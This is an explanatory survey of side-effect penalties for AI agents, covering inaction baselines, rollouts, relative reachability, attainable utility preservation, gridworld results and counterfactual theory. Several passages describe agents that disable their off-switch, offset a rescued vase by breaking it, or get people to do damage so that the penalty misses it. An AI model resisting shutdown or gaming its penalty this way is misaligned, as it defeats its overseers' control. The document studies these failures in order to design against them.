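In the diner example, a future task might require the food to be on the table. In the baseline the diner has eaten it, so n′ is infinite and the bonus is zero whether or not the robot saves the plate. More generally, max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so the bonus can't exceed γ^n′, which is what the agent gets by doing nothing. When the task reward is zero, no course of action scores better than the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. The proof covers deterministic worlds, where this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

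The initial inaction baseline is harder to obtain than the starting state, which only has to be recorded, because it requires a simulation that runs as long as the agent does. It also complicates learning, since standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. With this baseline, the same state can carry one penalty at step 10 and another at step 50, because the baseline changes over time. Flo, who summarised a 2020 post by Krakovna for the Alignment Newsletter, lists two ways around this. The program can draw a single baseline state at random from the simulation of inaction, or it can calculate one penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction.

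Turner raised a more basic objection in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 essay that introduced attainable utility preservation. He argued that an agent with the initial baseline gradually stops trying to do little and instead tries to preserve the opportunities of a course of events that ended long ago. He compared the actual world and the one the agent is trying to preserve to two non-parallel lines that grow farther apart the further one follows them.

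### Paying once for each change

Turner proposed the stepwise baseline to address offsetting. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards a drop, and a robot earns a reward for taking the vase off, which it does at step 5 of a 20-step episode. Let β be 1, and let the deviation be 0.1 at every step where the vase's condition or position differs from the baseline.

Under the initial baseline, the vase falls and breaks. A robot that rescues the vase and leaves it in safety receives a penalty of 0.1 at each step from 5 to 20, for a total of 1.6. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks at step 10, the actual world matches the baseline again and the total penalty is only 0.5. The robot still keeps its reward, so it scores higher by putting the vase back than by leaving it safe.

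Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 at step 5 for holding the vase when it would otherwise still be on the belt. At step 6, the new do-nothing copy starts from step 5, so the vase is safe in both worlds and the robot receives no further penalty. Putting the vase back would be a new change with its own penalty, bringing the total to at least 0.2.

Under this definition, a no-op also incurs no penalty in a deterministic world, because if the agent has just done nothing, sₜ equals the baseline F(sₜ₋₁). The agent can therefore always stop without adding to its penalty, whereas under the initial baseline it may have to keep acting to reduce the penalty.

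*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the example of a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The agent first compares opening the door and then waiting with waiting from the start. It then compares opening the door and walking with opening the door and waiting, and does the same for sitting down. Each comparison adds a penalty of zero or more, so no later action can reduce the total. According to the essay, however, an agent that expected people to react strongly to its plan could still reduce its penalty by first taking steps to soften their reaction.

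A fresh copy at each step also reflects what the agent has learned. In another of the essay's examples, an agent thinks it will probably stay on, then sees a person preparing to switch it off. From then on, doing nothing means being switched off. Resisting would greatly change what the agent can achieve, so resisting now incurs a penalty.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for the same reasons, namely that it does not penalise a single action repeatedly and does not penalise inaction. Its penalty covers only reductions in the tracked values.

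### The vase that breaks later

The fresh copy makes the penalty miss delayed effects. Suppose a robot on a roof drops a vase at step 1, and the vase breaks at step 4. The robot can open a safety net by remote control at any time before the vase lands. Let V be the reachability of a state in which the vase is safe, with γ = 0.9. V is 1 while the vase stands on the ledge, 0.9 while it is falling, because one action would still save it, and 0 once it has broken.

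| Step | Agent's world | V | Stepwise baseline | V | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase falling | 0.9 | Vase on the ledge | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Vase falling | 0.9 | Vase falling | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Vase falling | 0.9 | Vase falling | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | Vase broken | 0 | Vase broken | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase but receives a total penalty of only 0.1. The penalty at step 1 is small because the measure is calculated as if the robot could still save the vase. By step 2 the baseline includes the falling vase, so the fall adds no further penalty. With the initial baseline, the vase stays on the ledge, so the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for each of the first three steps and 1 for every step after that.

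If the robot had no net, reachability would drop to 0 at step 1, and the plain stepwise baseline would detect the damage. The baseline misses damage when the agent could prevent the harm but won't.

An inaction rollout closes it by predicting what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. The program makes two such predictions, one from the agent's current state and one from the baseline state. In the first, nobody opens the net and the vase breaks. In the second, it stays on the ledge. Krakovna and colleagues combine the values along each prediction, giving later ones less weight:

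**RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(Fᵏ(s))**

with the sum running over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then compares RV(b) with RV(s) instead of V(b) with V(s).

With the vase on the ledge, V is 1 forever, so RV is 1. Once the vase is falling, V is 0.9 for three terms and 0 afterwards, so RV is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.24. The robot's penalty is now about 0.76 when it lets go and 0 while the vase falls.

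The discount determines how much a delayed effect counts. If the vase took fifty steps to land, the penalty would be about 0.105 at γ = 0.9, barely more than with no rollout, and about 0.82 at γ = 0.996. Some implementations instead use a rollout with a fixed number of steps, and Naiff and Goel note that the designer then has to make it long enough to include the delayed effects that matter.

Rollouts also need a model of the world, but Krakovna pointed out in a reply to Flo that this model only has to predict the outcome of a no-op in each state. Simulating the agent's own future behaviour would require a full model.

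The assumption that the agent will stop after its next action affects how it plans. In one test in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a robot has to cross a dog's path without running it over. It delays until near the end of its plan, because stepping into the dog's path and then stopping would be harmful even though the complete crossing is not. This is reassuring if someone might switch the robot off halfway, but it can get in the way of ordinary work. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that can jump but cannot prepare its landing in the rollout, so the penalty treats every jump as a fall. They suggest a rollout in which the agent follows its current policy (its usual way of choosing actions). Armstrong's post *(In)action rollouts* likewise defines the comparison for any fixed policy, with the no-op as only one choice.

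Another limitation of rollouts is that the robot is penalized at step 1 for the broken vase whether or not it later opens the net, so that penalty gives it no reason to open the net. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this problem with a door left open, and Krakovna's post uses a red light.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise baseline into a complete penalty, which they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, as in the attainable utility measure described earlier. For each function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under it by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that function alone. The penalty for the action is

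**Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|**

summed over all the auxiliary functions. The no-op on the right is the stepwise baseline. The agent compares each action with doing nothing once, from the state it is in.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the rewards, so the formula divides it by the total value available after a no-op:

**Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)**

The agent's reward is then its task reward minus λ · Penalty / Scale, where λ does the same job as β.

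For example, a robot with three auxiliary goals could cross a room by going straight through a vase or around it. Each route again counts as one action.

| Auxiliary goal | Q, no-op | Q, through the vase | Q, around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Get to the charger | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Get to the far window | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| **Penalty** | | **10** | **1** |
| **Penalty / Scale** | | **0.5** | **0.05** |

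Crossing the room brings the robot nearer the window, and the formula counts that gain as well as the losses. If the straight route earns 1 and the detour around the vase earns 0.9, then at λ = 0.67 the robot scores about 0.67 on the straight route and 0.87 on the detour after the penalty. It takes the detour at any λ above about 0.22.

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the scaled penalty, because the raw penalty and the scale both grow tenfold, but adding a constant changes it. If all nine values in the table were 10 higher, the raw penalties would stay at 10 and 1 while the scale rose from 20 to 50, so the scaled penalty for breaking the vase would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Turner and colleagues show that added constants have no effect if the scale is the penalty for some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes making one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy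 as that action.

The formula has no rollout, so it can give too small a penalty, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. A robot will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary function pays 1 for every step on which the robot is on. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at step 1 secures this value. But a robot that waits at step 1 can still disable the switch at step 2, so waiting hardly reduces what it could attain. Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 at 1, but by their own definition of the reward it should be 0, since the robot is on at every step either way. A comparison with shutdown would make it 250. With a rollout, the comparison is with a robot that keeps waiting and is shut down, so the penalty becomes large.

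The measure can also miss damage far from the agent. In the comments on Krakovna's post, a defender of the approach conceded that an agent would not be penalised for breaking vases on the other side of the planet, because those vases would never affect its calculations of value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, a reward 5,000 steps away is worth about two billionths of its full amount. The measure protects what the agent could soon use, but people may care about other things.

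The no-op can serve as a baseline even if the agent can't choose it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which extends the penalty to agents that see only part of their surroundings, uses the no-op only inside a simulator. The agent itself can act, wait for a person's reply, or switch itself off.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the box world, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Each world has a safety score that the agent never observes, so the researchers can tell whether it behaved well even though its reward doesn't account for the side effect.

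In the first version of the experiments, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move, and the hidden score deducted another 10 if the box ended up in the corner. The short route therefore scored 35 and the long one 43. With relative reachability, the agent scored 43 for any β between 0.05 and 2. When the researchers instead penalised it for being unable to return to the starting state, it failed at every β, because any push makes that state unreachable. A penalty on how far the agent and the box had moved also failed, because a box pushed down into the corner has moved no further than one pushed to the right.

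The other two worlds have a conveyor belt. In one, it carries sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent should leave the sushi alone. In the other, it carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The first version compared only the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. With initial inaction and a penalty on distance, the agent scored 0 out of 50 in the vase world, because at low values of β it took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back, and at high values it never touched the vase.

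Relative reachability with the same baseline did not cause offsetting in that version. Krakovna and colleagues had set γ to 1, and after rescuing the vase the agent could still reach the baseline state, in which the vase was broken, so it received no penalty. They warned that a lower γ could bring offsetting back in a long episode, as small penalties added up.

The 2019 revision tested this and added the stepwise baseline with rollouts. It paired each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state and updates an entry after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers tried eight values of β and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. They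 rescaled the hidden scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi, except with unreachability | Leaves the vase safe | Corners the box only with unreachability |
| Initial inaction | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back if γ is below 1 | Corners the box only with unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Corners the box only with unreachability |

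With the initial baseline, the discounted measures led to offsetting and a score of 0 in the vase world, as predicted in the first version. The starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi world with both relative reachability and attainable utility. Among the discounted penalties, only those combining either of these two measures with the stepwise baseline produced the desired behaviour in all three worlds.

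In the box column, changing the baseline did not help unreachability, because the fault was in the other part of the penalty, the measure. In the vase world, the measure could hide a fault in the baseline. Relative reachability with γ = 1 prevented offsetting when it counted only losses of access. When Krakovna and colleagues made it count gains too, offsetting returned, because saving a vase makes more states reachable. *Designing Agent Incentives to Avoid Side Effects* describes the measure as a filter on the properties of the baseline.

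A fourth world tested whether the agents would let themselves be stopped. An off-switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The agents disabled it when the measure counted only losses, because staying on did not reduce their abilities, but left it alone when the measure counted any difference.

### Changing one part at a time

Turner and colleagues ran a separate set of tests in five gridworlds, where their agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They started with the full method and changed one design choice at a time, which makes each choice's effect easier to see.

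In each trial, the researchers gave the agent 30 random auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. All the agents except the ordinary learner and the variant without rollouts had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. To calculate the penalty, they simulated taking an action and then doing nothing until step 9. An agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from its hidden score if it caused the side effect.

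| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| Counts only losses | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| No rollouts | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
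| Relative reachability, initial baseline | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| No penalty | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |

Replacing the stepwise baseline with the initial inaction baseline changed only one result, in the world built to test offsetting. Using the starting state as the baseline instead made the agent block the pallet. Relative reachability failed two tests, one because it used the initial inaction baseline and the other because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and way of counting.

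A pass in the off-switch world means the agent left the switch alone and did not finish its task, because it couldn't do both. The agent without rollouts passed only when λ was above 1. No agent finishes any task at that setting, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent's reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

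Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world. If different goals had nothing in common, a designer would need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to concern crates in corners. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that damage which hinders one goal usually hinders many. This is easy to believe in a gridworld, because a cornered crate blocks access to a sizeable share of all the states.

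According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the two teams wrote their programs separately and got similar results, except with the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world. This agreement is good evidence that the baselines create the incentives that the arguments predict. However, both teams had built their worlds to display those incentives, and each world had one known side effect.

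### What the small worlds left out

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their calculations: the agent knew every state of its world, the program could work out how to get from any state to any other, and it could simulate inaction exactly. None of these assumptions holds in a large environment. A room with twenty breakable objects has about a million combinations of broken and whole ones, and so about a trillion pairs of states, not counting the robot's position. The number of auxiliary functions in attainable utility preservation doesn't have to grow this way, but the agent still has to learn how well it could do under each one.

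An agent still in training doesn't know which states it might make unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggested calculating relative reachability over a sample of states the agent already knows, and accepted that side effects would still happen during training. The published scores measure an agent's behavior after training, so they capture little of the damage it does during training.

The belts, pallets and people in these worlds also moved in fixed ways. The people did not react to the robot, so the tests never checked Turner's claim that the stepwise baseline accounts for people's responses. An action affected only what the robot touched. If the robot walked around the vase, the rest of its world stayed the same as in the copy where it did nothing, so the comparison isolated the robot's effects. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this would hold in an environment where small disturbances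 spread.

None of these worlds put the agent in charge of something like a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. The designers also supplied the no-op action. Larger simulated worlds such as SafeLife came later.

Finally, the researchers could find a workable penalty strength by trying several in a world where mistakes did no harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that the original form of attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will break it. The paper lets the designer replace the auxiliary values with any scoring function, and it adjusts λ while the agent is running using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a chosen limit. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes,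 provided someone can specify which outcomes are undesirable.

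## Which possible world counts as the one where the agent did nothing

In the gridworlds, the designers wrote both the world's rules and the no-op, so they didn't have to choose which idle world to use as the baseline. Outside a simulator, there are countless possible worlds in which the agent did nothing, and a penalty needs a rule for choosing among them. These worlds can differ in, for example, whether the shelf holding a vase collapses.

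Philosophers study this choice as part of the theory of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account from 1968 onwards. On this account, "if the robot had stayed still, the vase would be whole" is true when the vase is whole in the possible worlds most similar to the actual world among those where the robot stayed still.

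A side-effect penalty uses similarity to pick out the inaction world and again to measure how far the actual world is from it. Using the same notion of similarity for both would defeat the penalty. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase, and the designer takes as the baseline whichever idle world most resembles the actual outcome. In that world, the robot stays still and the vase breaks anyway because the shelf collapses, so the deviation is close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the robot burned the house down, because the baseline would then be a world where the house burned down from another cause.

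Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, argues that everyday speech already requires two notions of similarity. Someone might say that things would be very different if the driver had fallen asleep, but not if the driver had fallen asleep and a passenger had grabbed the wheel. Both claims can be true. But if we used the same notion to choose which worlds to consider and to judge how different they are, the worlds with the alert passenger would be the most similar ones in which the driver fell asleep, and the first claim would be false.

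### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to the similarity account. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. The account therefore seems to imply that pressing the button would have been harmless.

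Lewis replies by assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the launch system works perfectly. Under deterministic laws, two worlds that both obey them are either always alike or never exactly alike. A world that shares our past but in which Nixon presses the button must therefore break our laws somewhere. A few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain would be enough. Lewis compares four kinds of world:

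| World | What happens | Breaches of our laws | Match with our world |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Launch* | Nixon presses the button and the missiles fly | One small | Perfect until just before the press |
| *Different past* | Nixon presses the button as a lawful result of earlier events | None | Never perfect, even in the remote past |
| *Dead signal* | The signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small | Perfect until just before the press, then approximate |
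| *Cover-up* | The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of the press | One small, one enormous | Perfect except for a short time around the press |

In *Dead signal*, Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying an image of his finger is travelling into space. *Cover-up* removes all these traces, which requires a different breach of the laws of nature for each kind.

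If Fine's counterfactual is true, *Launch* has to count as the most similar world. Lewis works backwards from this to a ranking of what matters:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied breaches of law. This rules out *Cover-up*.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the facts match perfectly as large as possible. This rules out *Different past*.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches. This rules out *Dead signal*.
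4. Give approximate match little or no weight, even in matters people care about a great deal.

Lewis's ranking is meant to give the right answers about what would have happened, which is also what a designer needs from a baseline. He does not claim that the ranking is intuitive, and someone asked which world is most like ours would probably choose *Dead signal*.

### What the ranking implies for a baseline

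Armstrong and Levinstein do not cite Lewis, and neither does *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, so applying his ranking to baselines is an interpretation of the proposals, not an account of how researchers arrived at them. The interpretation still fits well. The ranking selects a world that matches the actual one until just before the action, departs through a small change that leaves the agent idle, and then follows the usual laws. A gridworld program does the same when it runs its idle copy.

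On this reading, the initial and stepwise inaction baselines use the same rule for selecting a world and differ only in when that world stops matching the actual one. The match ends at the start of the task for the initial baseline and just before the latest step for the stepwise baseline.

The penalty then counts the later differences that the selection left out. This is consistent, because selecting a world for comparison is a separate step from measuring how much it differs. But nothing in the selection keeps the two worlds similar after they diverge, and Lewis expected small differences between them to grow.

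The departure from the actual world also takes time. Lewis imagines a match lying a foot from the striking surface. To be struck at a given moment, the match would have to start moving slightly earlier, so the counterfactual world must depart before that moment. Similarly, a robot arm swinging at two metres per second cannot stop instantly, so the designer must either start the departure earlier or count slowing down as part of doing nothing. This problem does not arise in gridworlds, where agents move one whole square at a time.

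Lewis was unsure whether later resemblance should count a little or not at all. In a case from Sidney Morgenbesser, it seems to count. You decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet on heads, but this is true only if the coin also lands heads in the world where you bet.

In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment (2006) proposes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them more similar only if it has the same explanation in both. This principle handles both the coin and the button. The bet doesn't affect how the coin lands, so the result has the same explanation with or without the bet, and it stays fixed. In our world, no missiles fly because nobody pressed the button, while in *Dead signal* none fly because the signal vanished. Since the explanations differ, the absence of missiles doesn't make the two worlds more similar.

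A side-effect penalty needs some way to hold fixed the chance events that the agent doesn't influence. If a robot waters the plants during a lottery draw, the inaction world should have the same winning numbers. Otherwise, the robot might receive a penalty for changing who won. In a simulator, the designer can reuse the same random numbers in both worlds, but nobody can do this with a real lottery.

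### Objections to "the most similar world"

Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that philosophers should give up the whole approach. Several of the objections also apply to baselines.

One problem is that a supposition can leave too much open. Supposing that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots doesn't settle whether both would have been French or both Italian. "The robot did nothing" can be just as unclear. If a robot arm is holding a vase, doing nothing might mean that its motors hold their position, or that they receive no current and the arm drops the vase. Putting the vase gently on a table is a small change compared with holding it, but a large one compared with dropping it.

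Another objection is that there may be no most similar world. Suppose I had been over seven feet tall. If being closer to my actual height makes a world more similar, then a world where I am half an inch over seven feet is more similar than one where I am an inch over, and a world where I am a third of an inch over is more similar still. Lewis's account then implies, for every fraction of an inch, that I would have exceeded seven feet by less than that fraction. Together, these claims contradict the supposition that I would have been over seven feet at all.

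A baseline can have the same fault if the designer defines it by what the agent doesn't do. Suppose a vase stands 20 centimetres from the edge of a shelf, and a robot pushes it 30 centimetres, so it falls. The designer might choose as the baseline the world most similar to the actual one in which the robot doesn't push the vase off. A push of 19 centimetres is closer to the actual push than no push, and 19.9 is closer still. There is no closest case, and every close one leaves the vase almost at the edge. Defining the baseline by a particular action, such as holding still, avoids this problem.

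Hájek's objection from chance is harder to avoid. If I had tossed the coin in my pocket, it would have landed on one side or the other, but it seems wrong to say that it would have landed heads. Determinism does not help much, because deterministic laws give a definite result only if the supposition includes exactly how I tossed the coin, a point Hájek quotes from Dorothy Edgington. An account based on the most similar worlds can give answers that are too specific because it ignores worlds that are only slightly less similar.

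Hájek would replace similarity with conditional chance, which is how likely one thing was given another. The baseline would then be a range of possible histories with probabilities instead of a single history. The designer would still need to hold the past fixed, because a chance can depend on everything that happened before the action, and letting the past vary will give a different answer.

### Setting the action or learning about it

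The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that avoids ranking worlds. A structural causal model lists the relevant variables and gives each an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. To find out what would happen if X had the value x, Pearl's method deletes the equation for X, sets X to x, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl calls this operation an intervention and writes it as do(X = x). It resembles Lewis's small breach of law, because the action no longer depends on its usual causes while everything else works as before.

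*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses such models to define harm. In one example, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs lead to an 80% recovery rate, but only the second causes deaths that would not have happened without treatment.

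Let a be the action taken, ā a default action, x the patient's circumstances, y the outcome and U its value to the patient. The harm is

**h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))**

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced for this same patient. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. The drug kills 20% of patients, each of whom had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The other drug's expected harm is 0, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway.

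Calculating these numbers requires a causal model as well as recovery rates, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The definition also requires a utility function for the patient, so it depends on values that a general side-effect penalty was meant to work without.

The default action, like a baseline, filters out events the agent did not cause. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80. Her expected return is $100, but the actual return varies widely. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises all variation in the return never makes the trade, and if its aversion to risk is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises only harm compared with leaving the investment alone makes the trade once its aversion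 to harm is strong enough, because it is not penalised for the market's ordinary swings.

Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability instead of intervention. They ask what the world is probably like given that the AI is off, not what would happen if someone turned it off. The answers differ when the AI's inactivity is evidence of something else.

Suppose an AI opens the irrigation gates on a river every morning, but does nothing if a sensor has warned of a storm. The sensor gives a warning on 10% of days. With the gates shut, the valley floods on 90% of days with a warning and 1% of days without one. In one version of the case, opening the gates doesn't affect flooding; in another, it raises the risk on days without a warning to 90%.

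| | Gates harmless | Gates cause floods |
|---|---|---|
| Flood risk when the AI opens the gates | 1% | 90% |
| Flood risk given that the AI is idle | 90% | 90% |
| Flood risk on a calm day if someone makes the AI idle | 1% | 1% |
| **Apparent effect, conditioning** | **89 points** | **0** |
| **Apparent effect, intervention** | **0** | **89 points** |

Conditioning gives the wrong answer in both versions, assigning a large effect to the harmless gates and none to the gates that cause floods. If the designer also conditioned on the day being calm, the result would be undefined, because the AI is never idle on a calm day.

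In an example of Frank Jackson's that Kment discusses, Frank makes the same kind of mistake. He is on the tenth floor with no safety net below. He says that he would jump only if he had first put up a net, and concludes that if he jumped, he would be fine. Lewis calls this backtracking, because it changes the past to explain the supposition. In the AI's case, backtracking makes idleness look dangerous.

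The noisy wire protects Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal from this mistake as long as the gas blocks signals independently of the weather. The flood risk given a blocked signal is then 9.9%, the average over all days, and intervention gives the same figure. But suppose the low air pressure before a storm makes the gas less stable, so that it blocks nine signals in a million on days with a warning and one in a million on calm days. Half of all blocked signals then come on days with a warning, and the flood risk in the baseline rises to about 46%. The designer needs enough causal knowledge to rule out such a connection, which is much less than a causal model of the whole world.

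### People who respond to a silent machine

Intervention removes the causes of the AI's inactivity, but people may still react to the inactivity itself. If the people in the valley know that the AI stays idle only before storms, they will evacuate when it is idle on a calm day, so the inaction world will contain an evacuation. When the AI opens the gates as usual, it receives a penalty for the difference between an ordinary day and an evacuated valley.

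If an agent did nothing, people might also build or start another machine. Turner pointed out in 2018 that the agent's designers would probably decide the design didn't work and try a different one. If the new agent were similar, it too would have to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and it is unclear where the predictions would stop.

For the never-switched-on baseline, Armstrong and Levinstein point to a method in *Humans get different counterfactuals*. If the signal that switches the AI on has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and does fail, people might conclude that their whole picture of the world is wrong, or they might just switch the AI on again. The post therefore adds an earlier stage that blocks the signal 1% of the time, and hides from people which stage blocked it. They will assume it was the earlier stage, which is about ten thousand times as likely. They can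 plan for a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts, for example by committing in advance not to try again immediately. The AI still uses the one-in-a-million case as its baseline, but people in that world behave calmly. The drawback is that about one attempt in a hundred does fail, and the owners must then keep their commitment.

A backup AI creates a different problem. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a garden by trampling a flowerbed or going round it. If the robot does nothing, a second robot takes over the delivery and tramples the flowers. The baseline then contains a delivered parcel and a ruined flowerbed, so the first robot can trample the flowers without penalty. If the deviation measure counts every difference, the first robot even receives a penalty for sparing them.

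Armstrong and Levinstein use this effect deliberately. In one of their designs, a person, a chatbot or a simulated human brain writes a message if the AI is off, so the existence of a message no longer shows that the AI is on. They note that the penalty then gives the AI an incentive to imitate its stand-in perfectly. The design is only as safe as the stand-in, and the AI is no more useful than the stand-in unless the designer exempts some further result from the penalty.

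One remedy for the trampled flowers is to use a baseline in which the delivery robot is idle but the backup stays switched off, as it did in the actual world, so the flowers survive. Richens and colleagues observe that the puzzling cases for their account of harm also arise in the study of what actually caused an event. For more complicated situations, they define a version of harm that depends on the path by which an action has its effect.

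But keeping everyone else's behaviour fixed can also penalise the agent for other people's choices. In Turner's example, an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken it without the push. If the designer removes the push and keeps the person's movements the same, the vase survives in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for the person's decision.

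Turner proposed restarting the comparison at every step, as the stepwise baseline does, but counting an effect only if it also occurs at that time under the agent's full plan. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it therefore receives no penalty, even though the vase would have broken if the agent had stopped halfway. Turner intended this method to penalize the agent for its own effects but not for other people's.

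This lets the agent avoid the penalty by getting a person to do the damage. If the designer counts people's reactions as the agent's effects, the agent has a reason to prevent them from reacting. Krakovna replied that this second danger might be smaller than it looked, because keeping people from acting is itself a large effect. She also saw a trade-off between the two inaction baselines. The stepwise baseline discourages offsetting but allows manipulation, while the initial baseline does the reverse.

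Turner doubted that a concise formula could settle the question. It would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from an agent that does something ordinary, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner could not find a way to separate the two cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. In both cases the person breaks the vase only if the agent acts, so no choice of possible world supplies that judgement.

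### When doing nothing causes a crash

Even when the inaction world is easy to identify, it can be disastrous for a machine that has to keep acting. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. In slides from a talk, Krakovna (2019) listed as open questions how to define inaction outside toy environments and whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad. She gave the example of a car on a winding road.

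The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts penalises an AI driving a car each time it steers to keep the car on the road, as Krakovna explained in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Suppose the road has ten bends, with ten time steps of straight road between each bend and the next, and the car goes straight unless the AI steers. Let V be 1 while the car is intact and 0 once it has crashed, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the AI does nothing at a bend, the car leaves the road at once and the rollout has a value of 0. If the AI steers and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend and the rollout has a value of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

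With a measure that counts every difference, the AI receives a penalty of 0.65 at each of the first nine bends and 1 at the last, after which the road is safe. The penalties total about 6.9, so if arriving earns 5 and β is 1, driving home scores about −1.9. Braking to a safe stop at the first bend scores −1, and letting the car crash there scores 0. The penalty therefore makes crashing the best choice unless the task reward includes a large enough loss for it.

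A measure that counts only losses would not penalise steering, because the car is better off on the road than in the baseline, where it crashes. But if that crash removes every ability the measure tracks, no action can count as a loss, so the AI would not be penalised even for driving through a garden fence to take the bend.

The initial inaction baseline works better if the AI starts with the car parked. The car stays parked in the baseline, so steering safely adds little to the penalty and crashing adds a lot. But Lindner and colleagues point out an AI may take over from a human driver while the car is already moving. In the baseline, the car then crashes at the first bend, and the AI has to compare every later moment of the journey with a wreck.

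### A competent default

The obvious substitute for the no-op is a simple policy known to be safe. For the car, the default could be to stay in the lane and brake for obstacles. Both rollouts then follow the bends, so steering adds no penalty, while letting go of the wheel produces a large deviation. A robot arm's default could be to hold its position or lower whatever it carries.

The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) describes a much more detailed default for one task. Its model simulates how a careful and competent driver revises beliefs as a situation develops and chooses whether to brake, swerve or both. Waymo uses the model as a benchmark for driving behaviour, but a side-effect penalty could use a similar model as its baseline. An AI that runs a chemical plant would need a different model.

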